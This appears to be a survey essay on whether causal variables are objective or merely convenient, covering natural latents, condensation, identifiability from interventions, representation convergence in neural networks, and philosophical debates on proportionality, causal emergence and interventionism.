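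Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips the coin 2,000 times. X₁ is the first 1,000 flips and X₂ is the rest. The bias mediates exactly, because the two halves are independent given the bias. It is also approximately redundant, because either half alone gives a good estimate of it. The share of heads in each half is usually within about 0.03 of the bias. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent.

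Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler variable: whether most flips in the first half were heads. The second half usually has the same majority unless the bias is very close to one half, so knowing the second half leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first half's majority (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). Their theorem implies that the bias determines this majority to within about 0.12 bits. The majority isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two halves. Halves with 510 heads and 990 heads both have a majority of heads, but they lead to very different predictions about the other half.

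If only Alice's latent is natural, the guarantee is only that Bob can work out her latent from his. His latent might combine the bias with the results of the first ten flips, and then Alice could not work it out from hers.

Temperature is a better-known example. In a gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large chunk gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents like this one, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates. They offer this as an intuition and haven't proved it.

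The agents must already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and a different division can change the result. If X₁ and X₂ are single coin flips, neither reveals much about the bias, so the bias is no longer redundant. In the deck of cards, digit and ink are independent, so there is no correlation for a latent to explain. Digit and grue are correlated, but every combination of them can occur, so no exact natural latent exists. The theorem therefore assumes part of the choice of variables, whereas Garrabrant's finite factored sets start from outcomes that have not yet been divided into variables.

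A variable can also be a real cause without being a natural latent. Given Cheryl's potassium level, her banana eating and her migraines are independent, but seeing her eat a banana raises the probability of a shortage only to 69%. Another agent could assign the same probabilities by predicting migraines directly from bananas, without a variable for potassium. Conversely, a natural latent need not be a common cause. If one lamp exactly copies another, their shared state is a natural latent even though nothing else controls both lamps.

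### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) covers systems of variables, some about all the observations and others about only a few. The setup is like an information desk with a set of notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The theory measures the total length of the notebooks fetched, and a shorter total is better.

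Condensation differs from ordinary compression, which minimises the length of the whole description. In *condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski writes that compression mashes the information together, while condensation sorts it so that a small part is enough to answer a typical question.

In *elementary condensation* (2026), Kirchner gives an example with three words. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each word is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic takes 1 bit, and so does each choice between two words. The costs of several ways to file this information are as follows:

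| Filing system | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| A separate notebook for each full word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last system is best for every question. It has a notebook for the topic, labelled with all three words, and one for each remaining choice. The single notebook is just as short overall, but the clerk has to fetch all of it to answer a question about one word.

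No system can use fewer bits to answer a set of questions than the joint entropy of the answers, which is the average number of bits needed to state them all. The bit count for each variable excludes anything that the variables with wider labels already reveal. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions, as the last system does. By Eisenstat's objectivity theorem, if two condensations are perfect, then for each label, the variables with that label or a wider one contain the same information in both. If the bit counts are slightly above the minimum, the information is approximately the same.

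The topic is also a natural latent for the three words, because it can be determined from any one of them and the words are independent given the topic. One can turn any natural latent into a condensation by labelling the latent with all the observables and storing the rest of each observable separately, so the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. Condensation also describes variables shared by only some of the observables and details specific to one. Like natural latents, it depends on a prior choice, here of questions.

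Many datasets have no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one. In 2026 Eisenstat and others therefore examined what kinds of agreement follow from weaker conditions. One proposal concerns systems with few variables in which any large enough part of the relevant observations reveals each variable, given those with wider labels. Variables must also be nearly independent except through the wider variables they have in common. The agreement then depends on how different the labels are:

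- If all the labels within each system are clearly different, the variables of the two systems should match one to one.
- If this is true of only one system, each of its variables should match a group of variables in the other.
- If it is true of neither, a small set of variables in one system should still determine each variable in the other.

Eisenstat gives the example of a number that goes up or down at random at each step. One learner might store its value halfway through, then at the quarter points, and so on. Another might divide the sequence at different places, so the two would agree about the path but describe it with different variables. Their stored values do not match one to one, but a few values from one learner are enough to estimate any value from the other fairly well.

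Kirchner used the condensation cost to score features extracted from small language models, including GPT-2. One extraction method was a sparse autoencoder, which finds many directions in a network's activations, only a few of which are active at once. On artificial data with seven known yes-or-no concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. But when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier, a simpler method that finds the directions of greatest variation did better. On random stretches of web text, no method improved on storing each word separately by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner suggests that word positions may have been the wrong observables for such text. These experiments tested the cost as a way to rank methods, but did not test the main theorem by checking whether two good condensations agree.

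### Recovering hidden variables from interventions

Mediation, redundancy and condensation costs depend only on the probabilities of observations. Causal representation learning also uses interventions. It tries to recover hidden causal variables, and the graph that connects them, from raw data such as images. The variables are identifiable if every model that fits the data has the same variables, apart from harmless differences such as their order and units. Observations alone are generally not enough to identify them, because one can recode the hidden variables and adjust the function that turns them into images without changing the images.

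Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, proved that interventions can remove this freedom. They make these assumptions:

1. The hidden variables follow a linear causal model with normally distributed noise.
2. A smooth function turns the hidden variables into observations without losing information. It can be as complicated as a neural network.
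3. The learner has one dataset without interventions and several with them. Each intervention changes the rule for a single hidden variable, but the learner needn't know which one.
4. Each hidden variable is the target of at least one intervention, and every intervention is perfect, meaning that it cuts the variable off from its parents and leaves it random.

Under these assumptions, the data determine the hidden variables up to order and rescaling, and they also determine the graph.

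Spirtes's two particles show why this works. Suppose that a camera photographs them, and that their positions, P₁ and P₂, are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An experimenter then shakes the first particle, which raises the variance of P₁ to 4. A learner can train a classifier to tell the new photographs from the old ones. If both kinds are equally common, the log-odds that a photograph is new are

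0.375 × P₁² − 0.69

The log-odds depend on P₁ and not on P₂, so the learner can use them to work out how far the first particle is from the centre, however complicated the photographs are. Shaking the second particle reveals P₂ in the same way. This rules out the mixtures C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂, because shaking either particle changes both mixtures.

Buchholz and colleagues built a learning method on this idea and tested it on images of balls whose coordinates affected one another. With five balls, which have ten hidden coordinates in total, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. A standard variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, reached 0.31.

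The result depends heavily on the assumptions about interventions. Full recovery is impossible if even one hidden variable has no intervention. If the interventions leave some of the parents' influence in place, the data may determine only which variables are ancestors of which. If they change only the noise in variables that have parents, any graph fits. Interventions that fix a variable at an exact value can also fail to allow full recovery when the function from hidden variables to observations is non-linear.

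Other results relax different assumptions. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that two hidden variables can be identified without a linear or normal model. The data determine each variable only up to a recoding of its own values, which is the most that interventional data can provide. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, recover the graph between hidden variables from at most one unknown intervention per variable, without knowing the number of variables in advance. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, use sufficiently varied classes of data instead of interventions.

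Identifiability depends mostly on the assumption that each intervention changes one hidden variable. If a printer could change either the digit on a card or whether the card was grue, leaving the other unchanged, then by the same reasoning a learner should recover digit and grue, not digit and ink. Identifiability therefore means that learners will agree on the variables that the interventions single out. Whether those variables are privileged depends on whether there is a good reason to use those interventions.

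It is also a stronger assumption than it seems that a learner knows which interventions share a target without knowing what any of the targets are. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that this knowledge is equivalent to knowing every target, except for how the variables are numbered.

For language models, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that text depends on hidden concepts. If the possible outputs are varied enough and the context almost determines the concepts, a model's activations are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of those concepts. Two models could therefore represent the same concepts but mix them differently, and comparing their activations unit by unit would not show that they share those concepts.

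### What trained world models recover

A proof that the data determine certain variables doesn't show that ordinary training will find them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three kinds of world model on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, encoding the state after an action must give the same result as encoding the state before the action and having the model predict the action's effect. This resembles the consistency test for causal abstraction. Second, the encoding must preserve the full state, whereas a causal abstraction can discard information.

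The main measure compares the internal state that a model predicts several steps ahead with the state it later infers from what actually happened, with 100% as a perfect score. On the cart-pole task, TD-MPC2 scored 97.4% at ten steps when its inputs were the true positions and velocities. When it learned from camera images, it scored 29.6%, yet its controller earned high rewards. Another model, LeWM, scored 96.7% from images but earned little reward, partly because swinging up the pole requires accurate predictions over a much longer period.

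Velocities were one source of difficulty, because a single image doesn't show them. Supplying the true velocities improved the predictions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM, but not those of the third model, DreamerV3. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave LeWM the full state after recoding it with up to three layers of an invertible non-linear function. The recoding lost no information, but LeWM's predictions and rewards got worse as the number of layers increased. It solved the task only with zero or one layer.

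None of the models Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment. So two systems can succeed at the same task without converging on the environment's variables or on each other's. This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns agents that can pursue many different long goals, not agents trained for one task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples from simple, deterministic environments, not as evidence that all world models fail in this way.

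### Do trained networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. Under this Platonic representation hypothesis, the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence of convergence, along with the success of merging parts of different networks. They also note that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies and adults already share many concepts, though their similar brains could explain this.

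In the main recent test, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) gave 1,024 images to vision models and the matching texts to language models, then compared the activations of 204 pairs of models. Global measures of similarity compare the arrangement of all the examples at once. One local measure instead takes the ten nearest neighbours of each image in the vision model and counts how many of their texts are also among the ten nearest neighbours of that image's text in the language model.

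Gröger and colleagues found two ways larger models can look more alike by chance. Wider models produce higher scores on global measures even when the activations are unrelated. Deeper models have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best match. Chance has much less effect on the neighbour measure, which would average about 10/1,023, or 1%, for unrelated activations in a single pair of layers.

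To correct for chance, they shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, recalculated the best match, and repeated this many times. They used the level that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded as the new zero. If that level is 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14. They then measured how strongly similarity rose with the capability of the language model:

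| Measure | Type | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear centred kernel alignment | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Local | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Most of the apparent global convergence was therefore an effect of model size. After the correction, networks still shared neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours no longer matched. Comparisons of language models with video models showed the same pattern, although shared neighbours clearly increased only for the larger video models. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which examples are close to one another.

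This is good evidence of some convergence between quite different networks, but weak evidence that they use the same variables. Rotating a network's activations can mix variables that were separate, but it leaves all distances and neighbours unchanged. Two networks could therefore agree on all the neighbours and still use different variables. The networks were also not fully independent, because people took the photographs and wrote the text, and one family of vision models, CLIP, had learned from images paired with text.

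Transferring interventions between networks is a more direct test. An observer would find a variable in one network, make the matching change in another, and check whether the second network's output changed as expected. Zaghw and colleagues' transfer experiment was a small, synthetic version of this test.

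## Judging whether variables are causally real or merely convenient

Even if two very different networks learned the same variables, and interventions transferred from one to the other, people could still disagree about whether the variables were real. Some of the disagreement would be about the word, because "causally real" can mean at least three things:

- **Objective dependence:** the causal relations between the variables hold no matter who describes them.
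- **Superiority:** these variables are better for causal description than the alternatives.
- **Uniqueness:** no other variables are correct.

The deck of cards shows how the claims differ. Changing a card's digit but not its ink changes whether the card is grue (a green 0 or a blue 1), whatever language the printer speaks. This dependence is objective, but it doesn't show that digit and ink are better variables than digit and grue. Even if they are better, a model that uses digit and grue isn't necessarily wrong.

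### Natural properties, aims and perspectives

In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property resemble each other in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's language. All electrons have the same charge, for example, whereas a green 0 and a blue 1 have little in common except that both fit the definition of grue. For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions are in terms of those. Several philosophers, including Lewis, hold that only natural events or properties can be causes and effects. If so, green is a better causal variable than grue, regardless of what anyone wants to do with the cards.

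Finding out which variables are natural is difficult. Nobody can write out a definition of inflation in terms of particles, let alone compare its length with that of a rival variable's definition. One could instead call a variable natural if a successful science uses it. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, is wary of this approach because it comes close to copying scientists' choices without explaining what makes them good.

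Frederick Eberhardt's 2016 work on "green and grue" causal variables raised a further problem for uniqueness, which is that different causal models can seem to describe the same system equally well. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) generalise this point in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* One can take any variables and some actions that each change how often the variables take their values, then draw an arrow between every pair of variables without creating a loop. The resulting model can reproduce the result of every action if each action is treated as an intervention that replaces enough of the model's rules. With digit and grue as the variables, for example, printing every card in green replaces the rule for grue. Checking whether a model reproduces the results of actions therefore can't single out one set of variables. Anyone who claims uniqueness needs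 an extra requirement, such as naturalness or a limit on which interventions are allowed.

James Woodward defends superiority without relying on naturalness. In *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015), he assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and the working criteria described earlier specify what makes them better. In his view, people want causal knowledge so that they can work out how to change things, and they should judge variables by how well they serve this aim. The best route between two towns depends on whether a driver wants speed or scenery, but once the driver has chosen, the answer depends on the roads and not on anyone's opinion. Similarly, LDL and HDL are better variables than total cholesterol for someone who wants to prevent heart disease, because two drugs can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the disease. Franklin-Hall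 notes that, for Woodward, one of the main attractions of this approach is that it needs so little metaphysics.

According to Huw Price's causal perspectivalism, causation itself depends partly on the agent. On this view, causal concepts reflect the standpoint of creatures that deliberate and act, roughly as "up" reflects where a speaker stands on the Earth. People know more about the past than the future, and they act to affect the future. Price argues that this is why they take causes to come before effects, and that a creature oriented the other way in time would see the order reversed. Both creatures would face the same patterns of events, so Price doesn't think people can make a causal claim true by believing it. But he denies that the patterns themselves have a causal direction. If he is right, people and robots should still agree about the direction, since both act towards the future,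 though they might need different variables if they can do different things.

| Position | Objective dependence | Superiority | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural properties | Yes | Yes, whatever people's aims | Possibly, for the most fundamental variables |
| Woodward's view | Yes | Yes, for a given aim | No |
| Causal perspectivalism | Only for the underlying patterns | Only for a given kind of agent | No |

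### Whether causation is relative to a set of variables

Under interventionism, Woodward's account of causation, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. His 2003 definition applied to a given set of variables. Michael Strevens objected in 2007 that this makes causation relative to a person's perspective, because people choose which variables to include.

Woodward replied in 2008 that X is a cause of Y if at least one set of variables would correctly represent it as one. The choice of variables affects whether a particular model correctly represents X as a cause of Y, but not whether X is one. Cheryl's potassium shortage therefore causes her migraines even if her doctor's model has no variable for potassium. Woodward accepts that *direct* causation remains relative to the choice of variables, since adding an intermediate variable can make a direct cause indirect.

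McCain (2015) explains in *Interventionism Defended* that this reply works only if adding variables to a set never turns a cause into a non-cause. Strevens argued that it can. Suppose an experimenter gets people to drink more bottled water by feeding them salty food, which also hardens their arteries. Strevens claims that in a model with only bottled water and heart disease, the salty food counts as an intervention on bottled water. Heart disease increases, so the model represents bottled water as a cause. Adding hardened arteries to the model shows that the salt affects the heart by another route, so the salt no longer counts as an intervention and the model no longer represents bottled water as a cause. But on Woodward's rule, being a cause relative to one suitable set of variables is enough to be a cause, so bottled water would still cause heart disease.

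In a more elaborate version, the model includes the salty food, but people sometimes respond to it by drinking red wine, which offsets the harm. The salt then looks harmless overall. But the people who drink bottled water have no wine to offset the salt, so bottled water appears to cause heart disease.

McCain objects that Strevens's argument depends on the false premise that a variable can stop being a cause because another no longer counts as an intervention. The definition of an intervention seems to support McCain. According to McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, an intervention must be independent of the effect's other causes, whether or not the model represents them. The salty food was therefore never an intervention on bottled water, and the small model was wrong.

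This answer involves some circularity, because it defines an intervention by reference to what really causes heart disease. Strevens doubted that a definition of causation that relies on such facts can remove the relativity. Woodward can accept the circularity because he doesn't aim to reduce causation to something non-causal, but his answer doesn't give a critic proof that causal facts are objective.

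Even if the reply succeeds, it supports only the claim that dependence between variables is objective. By the same standard, a card's digit causes it to be grue, since a model with both variables represents this correctly. Total cholesterol also counts as a cause of heart disease, since some ways of changing it change the risk. The reply makes it easy for a variable to count as a cause and gives no reason to prefer one set of variables to another.

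### Proportionality and the pecking pigeon

Proportionality is meant to give a reason for choosing one variable over another. Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should contain just enough detail for its effect. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet paint chip. Scarlet seems too specific as an explanation, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson.

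In Woodward's version, changes in the cause should correspond to changes in the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets this condition, but one with a separate value for each shade does not, because replacing a taupe chip with a cyan one doesn't change the pigeon's behavior. A coarse variable could therefore be better than a fine one because it fits how the pigeon works, and not merely because it is simpler.

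Franklin-Hall objects that this test doesn't favour "red" at all. A variable with only the values "scarlet" and "cyan" also lines up perfectly with pecking, although it is more specific. One could exclude it by requiring the cause variable to cover every circumstance in which the pigeon would or wouldn't peck. But the pigeon also pecks if someone feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its brain electrically, so the requirement leads to something much coarser than "red":

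| Values of the cause variable | Does every change of value affect pecking? | What the variable leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Every shade separately | No | Causes other than colour |
| Scarlet; cyan | Yes | Other colours, and causes other than colour |
| Red; not red | Yes | Causes other than colour |
| Red, food, tickling or electrical stimulation; none of these | Yes | Background conditions, such as the lighting |
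| Any complete situation in which the pigeon would peck; any in which it wouldn't | Yes | Nothing |

The same reasoning would spoil ordinary scientific explanations. An ecologist might explain a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers. Under the requirement, this explanation would become "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake", which gives very little information about what happened.

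A defender of proportionality could also require stability, meaning that the relation should hold under many background conditions. This counts against the variable that joins red, food and tickling, because each needs different conditions to work. But the values of the variable in the last row already include all the conditions, so no change in background conditions can disrupt the relation. That variable therefore meets every requirement, even though it explains almost nothing. Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a further limit on variables. One option is to limit them to Lewis's natural properties. Another, due to John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can already manipulate. For instance, people can change someone's behaviour much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons.

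McDonald replies that causal models already limit the choice of variables suitably. A variable's values must cover all the relevant possibilities, and no two of them may occur together. If a paint chip could be any colour, "scarlet; cyan" doesn't cover the possibilities, so it isn't an alternative to "red; not red". But if the chip came from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint, "scarlet; cyan" does cover them, and the pigeon indeed wouldn't have pecked if the chip had not been scarlet. Things that can occur together belong in separate variables, so colour and tickling need one each. McDonald also assumes that a variable's values all describe one type of property of one object, which excludes the last two rows of the table. The reply depends heavily on this assumption, and explaining why colour is a proper type of property might require appealing to naturalness again.

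The dispute affects how strong a claim proportionality can support. On the weak view, proportionality only makes some explanations more useful than others. McDonald defends the strong view, on which only proportional variables are genuine causes. Critics reply that drinking hemlock would then not have caused Socrates's death, because eating it would have killed him too. McDonald answers that people who say drinking hemlock killed Socrates ordinarily assume he could have consumed it only by drinking. The alternatives are then "drinks hemlock" and "doesn't drink hemlock", which correspond to his death and survival.

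Proportionality therefore picks out a variable only relative to an effect and a range of possibilities. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, gives the example of someone pulling a lever that sends a train down the right-hand of two tracks, both of which lead to the station. If there could be only one train, the two tracks can't both be occupied, and pulling the lever isn't a cause of the arrival. If there could have been a second train, each track needs its own variable, and pulling the lever counts as a cause. Some philosophers would allow only "serious" possibilities. McDonald points out that if people determine which possibilities are serious, then what caused a particular event isn't fully independent of people. One could still hold that a more basic causal structure is independent of them.

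### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence tries to show by calculation that some coarse variables are better than finer ones. It applies to systems that move from state to state with fixed probabilities. Someone sets the system to each of its states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the number of bits that the starting state reveals about the next one:

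effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty once the starting state is known

Causal emergence is the amount by which the effective information of a coarse description exceeds that of the fine one.

Suppose a system has four states. If it is in one of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three. If it is in the fourth, it stays there. The coarse description merges the first three states into one.

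| Description | Uncertainty about the next state | Average uncertainty once the starting state is known | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 2 bits | 0.75 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| First three merged | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Knowing the current state is always enough to predict the next one at the coarse level, but often not at the fine level. The coarse description gains 0.19 bits, which Hoel's theory treats as stronger causation at that level. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives thermodynamics as a typical example, on the grounds that its laws have a stronger causal effect than the motion of individual molecules. *Emergence* (2025) reports that Klein and colleagues applied the measure to protein interaction networks in more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled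 ones.

The extra 0.19 bits, however, come from the words "equally often". With four states, the system starts in the fourth one a quarter of the time. With two, it starts there half the time. If both descriptions use the same interventions, dividing the remaining trials equally among the first three states, the difference disappears:

| Share of trials that start in the fourth state | Effective information, four states | Effective information, first three merged |
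|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| One half | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In general, merging states can't add information if the interventions stay the same. In this example, merging also loses no information, which is a good reason to use the simpler description. But this doesn't show that the coarse variable has causal powers that the fine ones lack.

Eberhardt and Lee raised a different criticism in 2022, arguing that interventions on the variables this theory favours can be seriously ambiguous. They also showed that the result can depend on whether a variable is dropped before or after states are merged. To see the ambiguity, suppose the third state in the example now leads to the fourth 30% of the time, and otherwise to one of the first three at random. Using Hoel's equal weights at each level, effective information is about 0.69 bits for the four states and 0.76 bits after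 merging, so the theory still favours the merged variable. But setting the system to the merged state could now mean a 0% or a 30% chance of moving to the fourth state, depending on which of the three original states the system is put in. Total cholesterol has the same ambiguity, and a higher effective information score doesn't remove it.

*Emergence* notes another limit: an observer has to choose how to merge states before calculating anything. The theory can compare only the candidate variables that the observer supplies.

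In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel revised the theory so that several levels of description can be real at once, instead of one level being best. Each level that contributes gets a share of the system's causal workings, and a system counts as more complex if these shares are spread over many levels. Hoel presents the new measure of causation as robust across background assumptions, which would answer the complaint about equal weights. A user would still have to check separately that each merged state has a definite effect.

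### Actions as the source of variables

Ambiguous interventions are a problem for anyone who starts with variables and then asks what it means to change them. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) start with actions instead, to avoid a circularity. Testing whether X causes Y requires an action that changes X without directly changing Y, but recognizing such an action already requires some causal knowledge.

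Janzing and Garrido Mejia therefore take a list of elementary actions as given and use it to define causal direction. X causes Y if the list contains only actions of these two types:

1. Actions that change X but preserve the relation between X and Y.
2. Actions that leave X alone but change the relation between X and Y.

For example, a child places a ball on a sloping track, and a sensor measures its speed at the bottom. An older child might start the ball higher up, which changes the starting positions but not how speed depends on position. Someone could also move the sensor, changing how the measured speed depends on position without affecting the starting positions. By this definition, starting position causes measured speed. To change the speeds while preserving how position depends on speed, someone would have to carefully coordinate changes to the child's behaviour and the sensor.

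Which of two variables causes the other can depend on the circumstances. One example is the total amount of food a hutch of rabbits eats each day and the amount eaten per rabbit. If food is plentiful, adding a rabbit raises only the total, while giving the rabbits an appetiser raises both. No action changes only the amount per rabbit, so that amount causes the total. If food is scarce, adding a rabbit lowers only the amount per rabbit, while supplying more food raises both. No action changes only the total, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

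The direction of causation between coarse variables can depend on which actions are available. Suppose that X₁ causes Y₁, while Y₂ causes X₂. Someone who can act only on X₁ and Y₁ will conclude that the average of the Xs influences the average of the Ys. Someone who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ will conclude that the influence runs the other way. Both are right about what their own actions do, so a causal relation can be relative to an agent's actions and still be objective. A robot and its owner could likewise have different causal models of the same kitchen and both be right.

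Some consequences are harder to accept. In one example, an urn contains red and blue balls, and the elementary actions are swapping a ball for one of the other colour and adding or removing a red ball. Since an action can change the number of red balls alone but not the number of blue balls alone, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If one could add or remove blue balls instead of red ones, the causal direction would reverse. With many types of ball in a sequence, moving the add-or-remove action from one end of the sequence to the other reverses every causal arrow. Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that this conflicts sharply with the usual idea that each rule in a causal model is an independent mechanism.

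They defend the definition by showing that it fits with more familiar kinds of causation. If ordinary variables control the elementary actions and the combined graph has no loops, the usual screening-off condition holds for the whole graph. They also prove that if one drops variables but keeps every common cause of those that remain, an action that changed one rule in the full model changes at most one in the smaller model.

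The main gap in this account of causal direction is that it has no criterion for which actions are elementary. Research in quantum computing on which operations are physically simple may be useful, but it doesn't help an economist decide whether a tax cut is elementary. Without an independent criterion, someone could choose the list of actions to get the causal direction they wanted.

### When an experiment can refute a causal model

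Even when people agree on a list of actions, they can disagree about which intervention each action carries out. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which both have an average of 0. A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that A's average will stay at 0 if Omar sets B to 5. If B caused A, A's average would rise to 2.5.

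Omar sets B to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to be more careful. He tries something else, A keeps its old distribution, and Sofia says she was right. But someone who thinks B causes A could reject the second attempt for the same reason. On their model A should have risen, so Omar must have intervened on A.

Sofia accepts an action as the intended intervention only if it produces the result her model predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every causal model that fits the ordinary observations passes every experiment. They also show that the rule is hard to avoid, because it follows from four conditions that look reasonable:

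- If an action has the same results as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates dependencies that the model's graph rules out.

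For any action that changes the observed frequencies, a rule that satisfies all four conditions is equivalent to Sofia's rule. Testable predictions therefore require dropping at least one condition. For example, a researcher could require every action to cut the variables it targets off from their parents, or to target only one variable. An action would then refute the model if no such intervention could explain its results.

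Total cholesterol shows how the rules differ. Suppose that the average risk score is again 2 × LDL − HDL, but LDL and HDL now have equal variances, so the slope of risk on the total is 0.5. A drug then raises average LDL by 1 and does nothing else. The coarse model predicts that average risk will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2. Sofia's rule allows the model's defender to say that the drug must also have acted on heart disease directly. Under either stricter rule, the result refutes the model, even if nobody knows that total cholesterol has two parts.

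These rules may be too strict, since a single awkward action can refute an otherwise useful model. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore consider counting only the simplest action that sets a variable to a given value. Suppose someone can move to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions bring a reward and one brings a penalty. A coarse model with only "left" and "right" predicts that going left brings a reward two thirds of the time. The model is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three positions at random. But if the simplest way is to walk to the nearest position, and that is the one with the penalty, going left always brings the penalty and the model is wrong. The test therefore depends on how one measures simplicity, and that measure must come from outside the model.

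Their framework implies that there is no unique causal representation. Many sets of variables can give correct predictions once someone has specified which actions count as which interventions. Correct predictions aren't enough to make variables interesting, since a variable that always equals 0 never leads to a false prediction. The framework also limits what the convergence theorems can show. Even if two learners recover the same variables from the interventions in their data, their causal model can fail for actions the data didn't include.

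Experiments on AI systems have the same problem. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that developers could try to make a language model more honest by training it on people's ratings or on a written set of principles. Researchers have no shared understanding of whether these are the same intervention on "honesty", or of which other traits they may change.

### Criteria for a claim of privilege

Someone who claims that certain variables are privileged should be able to say which of the three claims they are making. The following checks provide evidence for different ones:

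1. **Fix the interpretation first.** Before the experiment, list the available actions and say which intervention each one carries out. This makes the claim testable, but isn't evidence that it is true.
2. **Set the variable in several ways.** If different ways of setting it to the same value have the same effect, there is good evidence of objective dependence for that outcome and those actions. A single successful intervention shows only that one way of changing the variable works.
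3. **Compare rivals for a stated aim.** The rivals should include finer variables, coarser ones and recodings such as digit and grue. If one set does better on Woodward's criteria, this supports superiority for that aim.
4. **Widen the range of possibilities.** Show the pigeon crimson chips as well as scarlet and cyan ones. A variable that remains the best choice is less likely to owe its success to the narrow range of cases in which someone first tested it.
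5. **Use the same interventions at every level.** If a coarse variable has a higher score only because the interventions changed, the score is no evidence of extra causal power. If the scores are equal under the same interventions, the coarse variable has kept the information that the score measures, which is a reason to prefer it for simplicity.
6. **Look for independent agreement.** Agreement between learners that have little in common counts against one learner's quirks as the explanation. For variables inside a network, it does so only if the alignment maps are too restricted to fit any network.
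7. **Ask what excludes every alternative.** Uniqueness requires a reason to reject all other sets of variables, including recodings that make the same predictions. Natural properties could supply one if there were an independent way to identify them. Theorems about convergence supply one only after someone has chosen the observables or the interventions, so they establish uniqueness relative to that choice.

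## Predicting new actions from behaviour alone

An observer can try to predict a system's actions from a record of what it did and what happened next, without settling which variables are real or looking inside the system. Such a record is often the only evidence available. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer from it about the system's choices after a distribution shift. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people predict other creatures by attributing beliefs to them. Whatever goes on in its head, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps to predict what bears will do as the climate changes.

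Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem shows how to recover a causal model from an agent known to choose well after many shifts in its environment. Here, the observer may have watched the agent in only one environment. Many world models can fit the observed behaviour, and the observer wants to know whether they would all lead the agent to the same choice.

### Grounding and predictability

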